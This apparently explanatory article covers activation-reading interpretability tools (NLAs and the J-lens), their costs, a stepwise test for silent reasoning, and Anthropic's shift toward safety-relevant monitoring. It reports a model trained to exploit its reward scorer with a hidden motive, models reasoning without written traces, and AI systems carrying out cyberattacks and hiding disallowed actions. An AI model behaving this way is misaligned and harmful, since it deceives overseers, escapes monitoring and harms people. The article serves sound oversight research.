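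NLAs also helped in a test with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses, and an automated auditor had to discover this hidden motive without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one.

### Using the methods on an open model

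Outsiders can try both methods in a browser on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the internals of open models. Neuronpedia (2026) also links to code for training a new NLA. For the J-lens, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made matrices for several open models, and *J-Space*, an independent explainer, works through a small example on one of them.

A test of silent reasoning might go as follows.

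1. Choose questions with a known intermediate fact that is a single token and appears in neither the question nor the answer, such as "spider" in the question about legs.
2. Make the model answer at once, and discard questions it gets wrong.
3. Check whether the fact appears in the middle layers, and compare with similar questions that don't require it.
4. Swap the fact for another and see whether the answer changes to match. Repeat with unrelated words as a control.
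5. Test any lead from an NLA in the same way, and check its statements about the text against the text itself.

The J-lens takes much less computation than an NLA, since reading an activation needs only one extra matrix multiplication before the normal output step. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and running one on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Training an NLA also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the reconstruction score from 0.38 to 0.71.

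### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its main long-term goal of fully explaining how models work by breaking them into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways to study how models process information.

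The team wants to improve monitoring that inspects activations directly, partly because written traces may become less useful for monitoring. Lindsey cites the decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning.

Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigating such incidents is another reason to translate internal states into words, because a model's written reasoning may not show what led it to act as it did. NLAs can suggest explanations for a single incident, but they are too slow to run on every token during training, so routine monitoring will need faster methods.
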